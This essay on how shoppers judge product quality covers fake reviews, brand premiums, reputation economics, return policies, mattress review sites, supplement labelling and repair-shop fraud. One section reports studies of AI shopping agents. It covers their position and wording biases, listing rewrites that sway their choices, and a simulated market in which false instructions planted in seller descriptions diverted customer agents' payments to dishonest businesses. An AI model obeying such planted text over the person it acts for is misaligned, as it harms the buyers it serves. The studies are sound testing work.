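Sellers who manipulate ratings also risk having reviews deleted. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers He and colleagues had caught recruiting reviewers. The deletions seem well targeted, since most of the deleted reviews gave five stars. But half of the deleted reviews stayed up for at least 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. The products' positions in Amazon's search results also barely worsened in the two months after recruiting stopped, even though their ratings fell.

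Amazon has commercial reasons to do better. *Misinformation and Mistrust* combines data on products whose sellers bought fake reviews with a survey of how common shoppers think such reviews are. Its simulations suggest that fake reviews move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and ultimately harm the platform. Most of the loss to consumers comes from false information that leads to worse purchases. The extra sales did not last once customers left one-star reviews, which limits how long a seller can profit from a bad product but doesn't compensate the people who bought it first.

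Laws against fake reviews have become stricter. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and from paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on businesses that knew or should have known what they were doing. Britain's ban, which took effect in April 2025, also requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

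Early enforcement relied heavily on warnings and negotiated promises. The Federal Trade Commission wrote to ten companies in December 2025 about possible violations of its rule. The British authority began investigating fake reviews in May 2020, under older law, but Amazon did not formally promise stronger action until June 2025. A seller can complete a fake-review campaign in a week. Sellers may also be hard to reach, since about 84% of the products that He and colleagues could trace through American trademark records belonged to sellers in mainland China.

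### Reviews written by AI

Language models can write convincing text at almost no cost. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Weiyao Meng and colleagues asked people to tell genuine product reviews from machine-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the language models in the study did no better.

This probably matters less to shoppers than it seems, because Akesson's participants were already falling for reviews that a careful reader would have recognized as fake. Sellers in the Facebook trade also still bear their main cost, which is giving away a product to obtain a verified purchase. The greater danger is to shops that detect fakes by their wording. Amazon also has other evidence. Its deletions in March 2020 were concentrated among particular reviewers, which suggests that it considered how accounts behaved as well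 as what they wrote.

### Software that shops

Some people now let AI agents read listings, choose a product and buy it for them. An agent can read every listing on a page without getting tired, but sellers can study how it chooses.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They used real Amazon listings from eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. In one test, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. With a 1% discount, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose the cheaper product more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o failed 25% of the time. The newer GPT-4.1 missed small discounts in about 9% of trials. When one product was instead rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it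 in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and GPT-4.1 in about 15%.

These are ordinary errors, and newer models made fewer of them. Position had a larger effect. All three main models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position did little to help.

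Sellers can use an ordinary bias like this to influence the agent if they can buy the position. The models penalized products with a "sponsored" label, but only slightly. Even with that penalty, Allouah and colleagues estimate that an advertisement that moves a product from the bottom row to the top would roughly triple its odds of selection by Claude Sonnet 4. It would double the odds with GPT-4.1 and barely change them with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

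The wording of a listing also affects what shopping agents buy. The researchers gave another AI model the sales figures for all eight products and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. On average, the new description raised that product's share of purchases by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points, even though the product itself hadn't changed. If every seller did this, the gains might largely cancel out, since each rewrite in the experiment competed against seven unchanged listings.

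### What one sentence is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much wording affects a model's choice of product. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one description. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives the price increase that cancelled out each sentence's effect for headphones.

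| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the rival's listing: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

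Paying more for a popular or recommended product can be reasonable if the claim is true, although the models couldn't check it. The premium in the last row is harder to justify, because both listings give the same return rate. On a $130 pair of headphones, GPT-4o would accept a premium of about $29 for the more positive wording.

When prices were equal, every model in the table chose the product with the expert recommendation at least 75% of the time. This includes Claude Sonnet, so its low figures do not mean the sentences had no effect. They mean that it stopped choosing the recommended product after a small price increase. A test that used only equal prices would have missed this. At equal prices, several sentences each led GPT-4o to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but the price premiums they could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

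### Whether newer models resist

Sellers can also lie to an agent, or write text that poses as an instruction to it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested both in a simulated market where AI agents representing customers dealt with agents representing restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses were given descriptions with invented awards, invented popularity, alarming claims about rivals or false instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models were badly affected, and the false instructions often diverted all the payments to the dishonest business. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the most aggressive false instructions had some effect on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant and was almost unaffected.

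But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, and in some conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later one. A business could exploit this by replying faster than its competitors, without saying anything false. The agents also did worse with more search results. When the number rose from three to 100, the value that Claude Sonnet 4 obtained for its customers fell by about 65%, while GPT-4o's fell by only 4%.

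So newer models were better at spotting small price differences and resisting lies, but not reliably better at comparing offers. The results are also a weak guide to the strongest models of late 2026, because even the October 2026 study by Buecheler and colleagues relied mainly on older ones. A bias can also change from one version to the next. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Such a change can disrupt a seller's strategy, but it also makes earlier tests of the agent outdated.

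Agents may still free buyers from some kinds of influence. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), models chose between sellers offering the same product on Amazon. They gave more weight to ratings and price than Amazon's own default selection does, which heavily favours products that Amazon sells or ships. But dishonest sellers buy ratings. In the imitation shop, an extra 0.1 stars raised the chance of GPT-4.1 choosing a product to about 20% if it would otherwise have been 10%.

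## Headache pills and how brands replace judgment

Shoppers who distrust star ratings can rely on brands instead, as some did in Akesson and colleagues' experiment. A familiar name lets people buy a product without judging it, which saves effort, but they may pay more or get a worse product.

Headache pills are a good way to measure that cost because their quality hardly varies. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 of its own brand. Both tablets contained 325 mg of aspirin, and CVS encouraged customers to compare them. Anyone can read the ingredient and the dose on the box before paying, so both are search attributes. Buyers differ mainly in whether they know that little else matters.

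The products may still differ slightly. In 2006 a manufacturer recalled store-brand acetaminophen because some pills could contain metal fragments. Carrera and Villas-Boas's *Generic Aversion and Observational Learning in the Over-the-Counter Drug Market* (2023) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets production and labelling rules for older drugs but does not approve each manufacturer's version. It also reports that neither the FDA nor clinical studies have found differences in safety or effectiveness between original brands and generic equivalents from other companies.

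### What pharmacists buy

If national brands were better, people who know about medicine should be at least as willing as anyone else to pay for them. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) tested this with records from American households that scanned their shopping for the research firm Nielsen between 2004 and 2011. In surveys, the shoppers gave their occupations and picked the active ingredients of Advil, Aleve, Bayer, Excedrin and Tylenol from a list. The average shopper got 59% right, while pharmacists got 89% and physicians 90%.

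National brands made up 26% of the headache pills that the average household bought, but 8.5% in households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping. Even 8.5% may overstate how often pharmacists choose national brands, because someone else in the household may have bought the pills or the store brand may have sold out. Pharmacists who lived alone bought national brands 5% of the time, though the sample included only 22 of them.

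Among other shoppers too, those who could not identify any of the five ingredients bought national brands almost 40% of the time, compared with just over 15% for those who knew all five. This comparison is weaker evidence, because thrifty people may buy cheap pills first and then learn about the ingredients from the labels. The comparison between occupations largely avoids this problem, because the way people shop for pills rarely affects which occupation they choose.

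Income cannot explain the result either. Richer households buy more national brands, so pharmacists' salaries should make them more likely to buy Bayer. Nurses also bought more store-brand pills than lawyers, who have more schooling and usually earn more. Bronnenberg and colleagues compared households that had similar incomes and other characteristics and shopped at the same chain in the same area and quarter. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to choose the store brand. The gap was about the same among people who were not currently working, so staff discounts and free samples probably did not cause it.

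The gap between pharmacists and other shoppers shrank to 3 points, small enough to be chance, among people who knew all five ingredients and fully agreed that store brands were "just as safe". People with the same knowledge and beliefs made similar choices whatever their jobs, which suggests that the gap didn't arise simply because pharmacists care less about the comfort of a familiar name. But the study can't rule out a placebo effect. If some people get more relief from Bayer because they believe in it, learning the truth could make their headaches worse.

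The pharmacists' advantage fits Leike's claim that judging takes much less work than producing. They only need to recognise one word on the label, not test the pills or know how to run a drug factory. But the other shoppers could read the same word and still paid extra for about a quarter of their pills.

### Salt, sugar and ice cream

Chefs favor store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda much as pharmacists favor store-brand aspirin. They bought store brands of these staples 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average household, and the gap was still 12 points after adjusting for income and other differences. Expertise in one kind of product mostly didn't carry over to the other. Pharmacists, physicians and other health workers were no more likely than similar households to buy store-brand staples, although chefs did buy more store-brand headache pills.

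Expertise made much less difference to brand choice for food and drink than for health products. Being a pharmacist or physician reduced the chance of buying a national brand by about a quarter on average across 50 types of health product, while being a chef reduced it by only 2% across 241 types of food and drink. If chefs know what they are buying, most shoppers who pay extra for branded cereal or yogurt are getting something they value.

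Chefs may not know that, however, because they can know how to cook without knowing how a particular supermarket's yogurt tastes. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2020), in *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, ran blind tastings at Mariano's, a supermarket chain in the Chicago area. Shoppers tried the chain's own cookies, Greek yogurt or ice cream alongside Oreos, Chobani or Breyers. Beforehand, 81% said that the chain's food was at least as good as national brands. Only 44% expected to prefer it in the tasting, but 72% did.

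The tasting changed what people bought, but not for long. The next week, the store brand's share of participants' purchases in that category rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 8%. Between the second and fifth months, the increase was only 2 points. Mariano's has an unusually good range of its own products, so the 72% may not apply to other chains. But most of these tasters preferred the cheaper product when they judged the food for themselves, and many still went back to their old habits.

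### What better judgment would save

American shoppers would have spent $44 billion less a year on packaged goods if they had always chosen a comparable store brand when one was available, according to the painkiller study. Their loss from poor judgment is smaller than that, because many would have given up products they had good reason to prefer. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that the average household would gain $7.92 a year, at current prices, if it knew as much about health products as a pharmacist and as much about food as a chef.

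Their figures imply that only about $1 of this comes from headache pills. The gain from those pills would be about four times as large if every buyer became well informed and manufacturers changed their prices in response. These estimates are rough because they rely on a simplified model of how shoppers choose and companies set prices. But they suggest that so many people never learn to judge these products because the mistake, though frequent, costs them little.

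Giving shoppers the facts may not be enough to change this. Carrera and Villas-Boas put labels under generic drugs in six Californian supermarkets for four weeks. Labels stating that the generic had the same active ingredient as the brand, and in some cases that the FDA had found the two equivalent, had no effect on generics' share of sales. Labels showing how many other customers bought the generic or the brand raised that share by 6 percentage points. The six shops shared five kinds of label, so differences between shops may explain part of this result. If it holds more widely, shoppers give other customers' choices more weight than a statement from the regulator, even though those customers know no more than they do.

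### Why a brand can be a reasonable guide

Someone who buys Bayer aspirin without reading the label pays too much, but the pills work. The main argument for relying on brands is that a company that expects to sell under the same name for years has a reason to keep quality up, so its customers can get a good product without being able to judge it.

However, a firm must have future profits to lose. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagine a market without courts, where buyers cannot judge quality before paying but everyone immediately hears about any firm that cheats. Even there, the threat of losing customers fails if competition has pushed prices down to cost, because a firm loses nothing when unprofitable sales disappear. Buyers therefore have to pay more than the product costs to make, a premium that Klein and Leffler compare to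 "protection money".

They also argue that advertising can reassure buyers even if it contains no information about the product. Money spent on building a name is lost if the name becomes worthless, so a heavily advertised brand has much more to lose by disappointing its customers than an obscure Amazon seller whose name nobody remembers.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how much extra buyers must pay. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), contains the calculation. Let *c* be the cost of making a good product and *c*₀ the cost of making the worst version the firm could sell. Let *p* be the price and *r* the interest rate over one period, which is how long buyers take to discover the quality. An honest firm earns *p* − *c* in every period, and the whole stream of profits is worth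 (*p* − *c*)(1 + *r*)/*r* today. A firm that cheats earns *p* − *c*₀ once and then loses its customers. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

p ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

Suppose a good kettle costs $20 to make and a bad one $12, buyers discover the difference within a year, and the interest rate is 5%. The price must then be at least $20.40, because an extra 40 cents a year, for as long as the firm stays honest, is enough to offset the one-time gain of $8 from selling a bad kettle as a good one.

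Buyers pay far more than this for branded painkillers. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that national brands sell for about six times their manufacturing cost and store brands for about twice theirs. By the formula, aspirin should need only a small premium, because drug rules make it illegal to sell very poor pills, which keeps *c*₀ close to *c*. CVS also has a reputation to protect. Bayer may have a stronger incentive to maintain quality, but this benefits buyers little if CVS's incentive is already strong enough.

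A high price does not prove that a firm is honest, either. As Klein and Leffler acknowledge, buyers who do not know a firm's costs cannot tell whether it charges more because it has a reputation to protect or because it is inefficient. Higher prices would also fail to keep a firm honest if everyone knew when it would close. The firm would cheat in its last period, so buyers would refuse to pay extra then. That would leave the firm with nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Uncertainty about the closing date can prevent this.

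Above all, buyers have to notice poor quality, though they need not be perfect judges. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) showed that even when buyers judge products imperfectly after use, good firms can still attract more customers because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. But a firm can profit from poor quality as long as its reputation remains better than its products. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) concludes that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality after a delay.

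### How slowly opinions follow quality

A change in a product's quality can take a long time to affect how people perceive it. In *How Does Objective Quality Affect Perceived Quality?* (2006), Mitra and Golder followed 241 products in 46 categories over 12 years. They took measured quality from Consumer Reports and perceived quality from an annual survey in which more than 30,000 people rated products from 0 to 10.

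Perceptions took about six years on average to fully reflect a change in measured quality. About 20% of the eventual effect appeared in the first year, and about 35% by the end of the second. Declines in quality affected perceptions more and faster than improvements did, which helps buyers because it shortens the time a firm can profit from cutting quality.

The 52 products with the strongest reputations gained recognition for improvements three years sooner than other brands and lost it for declines one year later. A trusted brand therefore has longer to profit from a drop in quality, although it also has more to lose. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose these products. They used rankings of leading brands from 2000 and 2001, at the end of the period, so a famous brand that had quickly lost its standing in the 1990s might not have qualified.

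The survey probably makes buyers look slower than they are, because people could rate products they had never used. The owner of a bad vacuum cleaner may find out within a week, while the public takes years to hear about it. The data also end in 2000, before online reviews became common, so news of a bad product may spread faster now. But brands may influence the reviews too, as de Langhe suspected.

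Slow learning raises the price of honesty. If buyers' opinions close a share *s* of the remaining gap between reputation and actual quality in each period, Shapiro's condition becomes

p ≥ c + (r/s)(c − c₀)

The pattern in the first two years roughly matches an *s* of 0.2 a year. The kettle must then sell for at least $22 instead of $20.40, because the necessary premium is five times as large. That is still affordable, so a six-year delay does not by itself make reputation useless. But reputation then works only if the firm cares about profits several years away. If its managers value next year's money 20% less than this year's, *r* rises to 0.25 and the kettle must sell for $30, 50% more than it costs to make.

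Paying more also does not seem to have bought much quality in these markets. Mitra and Golder found a correlation of only 0.16 between price and measured quality, with 0.20 for durable goods and 0.07 for the rest. By the formula used earlier for Amazon ratings, a correlation of 0.16 means that the more expensive of two products would be the better one about 55% of the time.

As *s* approaches zero, the necessary premium grows without limit, which fits Wentworth's view that companies leave unnoticed flaws in place. Warranties and the threat of lawsuits can make cheating more expensive, but they also depend on somebody finding the fault.

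## What buyers of mattresses, supplements and repairs learn after paying

A seller with a bad reputation loses later sales, but that does little for the customer who already has the bad product. A refund helps that customer, but only if they discover the problem in time to claim it. Mattress buyers learn a good deal about their purchase within weeks, but supplement buyers learn little about what is in theirs, and people who pay for a repair may never find out whether they needed it.

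### A hundred nights at home

A shopper who lies on a mattress for ten minutes can tell whether it is soft, but not whether their back will ache after a month of sleeping on it. Online sellers such as Casper therefore let customers try the mattress at home, commonly for 100 nights, and return it for a refund without proving that anything is wrong with it.

Returning a mattress still takes trouble. The buyer has to arrange for someone to collect it and start the search again, and may have to pay a fee. Suppose the price is *P*, the trouble and fees are equivalent to a cost of *k*, and the mattress turns out to be worth *u* to the buyer. Returning it makes sense only if

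u < P − k

If the expense and trouble of returning a $1,000 mattress amount to $150, a buyer who decides it is worth only $900 will keep it despite regretting the purchase. A low return rate therefore doesn't show that most buyers chose well.

American retailers expected customers to return 15.8% of sales in 2025, according to the National Retail Federation's *Consumers Expected to Return Nearly $850 Billion in Merchandise in 2025* (2025). The federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) puts the figure for online sales at 19.3%. Handling a product in a shop may prevent some mistakes, which could partly explain the gap, but people also buy different things online. Neither figure is a good guide to mattress returns, because a mattress is much harder to send back than a shirt.

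*The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers. It distinguished five ways a return policy can be generous: allowing more time, refunding a larger share of the money, requiring less effort, covering more kinds of goods, and giving cash rather than store credit. RetailWire reported that, overall, generous policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. Covering more kinds of goods increased returns, but allowing more time reduced them. In destinationCRM's *Return Policies Affect Consumer Behavior*, Freling suggested that people with more time may grow attached to the product or forget to send it back.

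A longer trial gives the buyer more evidence but makes them less likely to act on it. Some people who keep a mattress for 100 nights have learned that it suits them, and others have just got used to having it.

Even so, a trial costs the seller of a bad mattress more than the seller of a good one, whereas fake reviews are often most profitable for sellers of poor products. Suppose a company earns $400 on each mattress a customer keeps and loses $300 on each one returned, because it pays for transport and can't sell a used mattress as new. If 10% of customers return the mattress, the company makes an average of $330 per order. At 40% it makes $120, and above about 57% it loses money.

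A trial period protects buyers only from faults that appear before it ends. If the foam sags in the third year, the buyer has to rely on the warranty, which typically covers a dip deeper than a stated measurement, often about an inch, but not a loss of comfort. During the trial, the buyer's opinion is enough, but a warranty claim needs a defect that both sides can verify, and many of the ways a mattress gets worse don't produce one.

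The buyer also has to connect the problem with the product. Wentworth had a sore neck for a long time before he suspected his desk and chair, and a person with a sore back can blame age, exercise or stress instead of the bed.

When returns need no proof, sellers can't check whether a customer is telling the truth. The National Retail Federation found that 9% of returns were fraudulent. Nearly three-quarters of retailers now charge for at least some returns, according to EMARKETER. These fees may discourage abuse, but they also lead honest customers to keep more things they regret buying.

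### Who pays the mattress reviewers

A trial covers one mattress at a time. The Hustle's *Casper's war on mattress bloggers* counted more than 100 competing mattress companies, and completing a 100-night trial with 100 of them would take 27 years. Buyers still need somebody to tell them which mattress to try first, so many look for a review site.

These sites often earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys. The Hustle gives the example of a reviewer who earned about $50 on a $1,000 mattress from Leesa, one of Casper's rivals. A site paid this way gains nothing by recommending a brand that pays no commission, however good its mattresses are.

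In April 2016 Casper sued three review sites, alleging that they did not conspicuously disclose payments from its competitors. One was Sleepopolis, run by Derek Hales. According to an account of *Casper Sleep, Inc. v. Hales* (2016), Hales disclosed his commission arrangements in at least three places on the site and had none with Casper. But Star Tribune's *Online mattress makers and reviewers are too close for comfort*, citing Fast Company, reports that he did not disclose a $40,000 payment from Leesa. Ben Trapskin, another reviewer whom Casper sued, told the newspaper that his contracts with some companies barred him from revealing his commissions. Readers of such a site may know that it earns money from their purchases without knowing which recommendation earns it the most.

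The two other sites settled quickly, and their negative reviews of Casper disappeared. Many onlookers suspected that Casper had made this a condition of settling, according to the Fast Company article quoted in *Sketchy Mattress Review Websites*. Hales settled later. Casper had accused reviewers of taking its rivals' money, but it then lent another company money to buy Sleepopolis, one of the best-known review sites. Gizmodo's *Mattress Startup Casper Sued a Mattress Review Site* reports the loan, and GoodBed, itself a mattress information site, puts it at $5 million.

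Some manufacturers had even closer ties to the sites that ranked them. Casper complained to the National Advertising Division, part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation, that two ranking sites looked independent but were advertising for its competitor Amerisleep. Amerisleep replied that its disclosures were clear. The division recommended that Amerisleep discontinue or modify the sites, according to BBB National Programs' *NAD Recommends Amerisleep Discontinue or Modify 'Native Advertising' Websites SleepJunkie.org and SavvySleeper.org*. Casper also complained about another competitor, Saatva. BBB National Programs' *Luxury Mattress Manufacturer, The Saatva Company, Should Exercise Caution Making Claims* (2020) reports that the division found no evidence that Saatva had ties that affected review sites' independence, though it questioned Saatva's claim to be America's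 "best-reviewed" luxury sleep brand.

The recommended mattresses may still have been good, and commissions alone don't make a reviewer dishonest. Consumer Reports earns them too, and says it spends the money on its nonprofit work. Home trials limit the damage from a biased review, because a buyer who hates the mattress can return it. They help much less when a buyer finds the mattress acceptable and never hears of a better one at the same price.

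### What is in the gummy

Buyers learn much less from using supplements, which Leike conceded were an exception to his argument. For example, people take the hormone melatonin to help them sleep. Sleep varies from night to night, so a buyer can learn very little from one good or bad night about whether a pill worked, and nothing about how many milligrams it contained. In the United States, the FDA does not approve supplements before they go on sale.

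In 2023 Pieter Cohen and colleagues published tests of 25 melatonin gummy products in the medical journal JAMA. Only three contained within 10% of the labeled amount of melatonin, according to Patient Care's *Melatonin gummies may have a higher dose than indicated on label*. Among products with detectable melatonin, the amount ranged from 74% to 347% of what was on the label. At those extremes, a gummy labeled as 3 mg would contain 2.2 mg or 10.4 mg.

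The sample was small, but if the 25 products had been drawn at random, the true share of mislabeled products could plausibly be from 70% to 96%, so most gummies would still fail. Drug Topics' *Inaccurate labeling of melatonin gummies cause for concern for pediatric consumption* notes that the researchers tested only one sample from each brand, so they could not tell whether the amount varied between batches. The results also may not apply to tablets or capsules.

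The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the supplement industry's main trade association, objected in *JAMA Research Letter Raises False Alarm Over Levels of Melatonin in Gummies* (2023) that the researchers had confused products for adults with products for children. This objection may weaken the researchers' warning about children, but the labels are still inaccurate. Manufacturers sometimes add extra of an ingredient because it breaks down in storage, which could explain a modest excess but hardly one of 247%.

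An accurate label isn't always enough for a buyer to judge a product either. *Validated UHPLC Methods for Melatonin Quantification Reveal Regulatory Violations* (2025) reports on melatonin supplements bought online in the European Union. Two that came through a registered Belgian pharmacy were labelled as 1 mg and 3 mg doses, though Belgium's limit for supplements is 0.3 mg a day. The 1 mg product was legal in Italy, where it came from. Customers could read the doses on the labels, but they needed to know Belgian law to see the problem.

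### How much lead is too much

Protein powder can contain lead, which has no taste at the levels found, and any harm would build up slowly and be almost impossible to trace to one product. In autumn 2025, Consumer Reports tested 23 powders and shakes. In more than two-thirds of them, a single serving contained more lead than its experts consider safe to consume in a day. Further tests, published in January 2026, found much less worrying amounts. Consumer Reports' *Best Chocolate and Vanilla Protein Powders and Shakes* names 10 of the 28 products tested as better choices for daily use. They include one from Walmart's Equate brand and two plant-based products, so neither a famous name nor the source of the protein was a reliable guide.

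NPR's *A study found lead in popular protein powders* (2025) reports that the two highest results were 7.7 micrograms of lead per serving in a Naked Nutrition powder and 6.3 in one from Huel. Naked Nutrition replied that its product was a weight-gain powder with an unusually large serving, and that its lead content per gram was consistent with other plant-based products. Lead per gram is a fair way to compare ingredients, but someone who drinks a full serving every morning takes in all the lead in it, however large the serving is.

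Huel objected to the limit itself. Consumer Reports used 0.5 micrograms a day, a level from California's Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about certain chemicals. That level has a very large safety margin. The FDA's reference level for lead from food is 8.8 micrograms a day for women of childbearing age. A serving of the worst powder contained about 15 times the Californian level but just under 90% of the FDA's. A laboratory can measure the lead, but a buyer still has to decide which limit to trust, and few know enough toxicology to do that.

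### What a seal covers

Certification seals spare the buyer some of this work. Two of the best known in the United States come from USP, which sets standards for medicines, and NSF, a testing organization. For its "Verified" mark, USP checks that a supplement contains the ingredients and amounts on its label, that contaminants are below set limits, and that a pill breaks down properly in the body. It also inspects the factory and later tests products bought from stores. NSF's "Certified for Sport" program also tests for substances banned in athletics.

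Such a program should have caught most of the mislabeled gummies if they had gone through it. But neither seal certifies that a supplement works, or that it is safe for a particular person to take with their other medicines. A customer can buy exactly 3 mg of melatonin, free of contaminants, and get no benefit from it. Each organization also sets its own contaminant limits, so a certified powder might still fail a stricter test such as Consumer Reports'.

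Manufacturers choose whether to apply for certification, and they pay for it. A missing seal is therefore hard to interpret, since the maker of a good product may have skipped certification to avoid the cost. A seal lets buyers check a credence attribute before paying, but only if that attribute is on the certifier's list.

### The old part in the trunk

A supplement buyer at least knows what they meant to buy. Someone whose car makes a strange noise has to ask the mechanic what they need, and the same mechanic then sells it to them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways an expert can cheat such a customer. *Undertreatment* is a cheap repair that fails to fix the problem. *Overtreatment* is an expensive repair when a cheap one would have been enough. *Overcharging* is doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one.

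Which of these to expect depends on what the customer can check. Suppose the customer pays only if the car works afterwards, but can't see what the mechanic did. The mechanic then earns nothing by undertreating, and has no reason to overtreat either, since he can do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one. If the customer asks for the old parts back, the mechanic can no longer charge for replacing a part that is still in the car, but he can replace a working part if that is more profitable.

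Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite evidence that experts exploit this position. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may avoid some operations because they know more, much as pharmacists buy store-brand aspirin, but doctors' families may also be healthier. An American government survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

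In their model, however, experts can profit most by being honest if three conditions hold. Customers must be similar to one another. Diagnosis and repair must be much cheaper together than apart, so that customers stay with the expert who examined the problem. Finally, either the customer must be able to check which repair the expert carried out, or the expert must be liable if the repair doesn't work.

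When customers can check which repair was done, prices can remove a garage's financial reason to recommend the wrong one. If a cheap repair costs the garage $20 and an expensive one costs $60, it can charge $60 and $100 and earn $40 either way. Customers who understand this can trust the diagnosis without being able to judge it. They only need to compare the garage's profit on each repair, though in practice they would have to know its costs.

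### Nine hundred students and a broken market

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested these ideas in a laboratory with 936 students, who played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer's problem was equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive repair, and only the seller knew which. The cheap repair cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. A successful repair was worth 10 points to the buyer and a failed one nothing. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

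If sellers are selfish and there are no safeguards, trade in this market should stop. Sellers would always do the cheap repair and charge the higher price. That repair would work half the time, so it would be worth 5 points on average to a buyer. Buyers could get 1.6 points by staying away, so they would pay at most 3.4. Prices had to be whole numbers, so a seller could charge at most 3, for a profit of 1. Sellers could also get 1.6 by staying away, so they would not trade.

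The researchers then varied four conditions. Under liability, sellers had to provide a repair that worked. With checkable work, they had to charge for the repair they had actually done. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, and with competition, they could choose among four sellers. In theory, either liability or checkable work alone should have made the market fully efficient. The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that each market achieved.

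| Safeguard | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Checkable work | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and checkable work | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. In markets without liability, reputation or competition, sellers gave an inadequate repair to more than half of the buyers who needed the expensive one. As a group, buyers in these markets earned an average of about 1 point per round, less than they would have earned by never trading.

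In theory, when buyers could check the work, sellers should have set prices that gave them the same profit on both repairs, but they did so only about 4% of the time. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one, for profits of 4 and 2. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that sellers found these prices fair because honest service would have given buyers and sellers equal gains. But sellers could earn more by doing the cheap repair when the expensive one was needed, and most buyers accepted the prices anyway or gave up trading.

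When the only safeguard was that buyers could check the work, sellers whose prices earned them the same profit on either repair still did the expensive one for about 40% of the buyers who needed only the cheap one. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked earning less than the buyer. At prices of 4 and 8, an honest cheap repair left the buyer with 6 points and the seller with 2, while an unnecessary expensive repair left each with 2.

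Even with no safeguards, 27% of sellers provided the right repair in every round, which is better than the theory predicts. Buyers could not identify these sellers in advance.

Liability did not make sellers charge honestly either. When buyers could not check the work, sellers who had done the cheap repair still charged for the expensive one in 75% of the cases where the prices differed. This cost buyers little because the two prices were usually close. Competition lowered prices by about two points, but under liability it lowered them so far that sellers would have earned more by not trading. In a real market, sellers might leave until prices recovered.

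In one respect, the experiment makes liability look more effective than it is, because the software prevented sellers from providing a repair that did not work. A real customer has to prove that the repair failed. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that this can be impossible, as when a patient feels pain but can't prove it to a court. The outcome may also depend on what the customer did after the repair, such as ignoring a car's warning light for a month.

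### Laptops with loose memory

The same researchers and others have since run experiments in real shops without the staff knowing. In a 2016 study, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took computers with a known fault to 61 repair shops in Austria and told some of the shops that insurance would pay. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and about €129 with it, mostly because shops supplied unneeded parts and charged for more working time.

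TechSpot reports that five shops charged for unnecessary repairs, and that all five had heard about the insurance. If insurance made no difference and the researchers had split the shops evenly, this would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Four shops billed for parts they had not installed, two in each group. Customers in both groups knew equally little about computers, but the groups differed in whether the shop expected anyone to mind the price. An uninsured customer who can't judge a repair can still complain about a high bill or go elsewhere.

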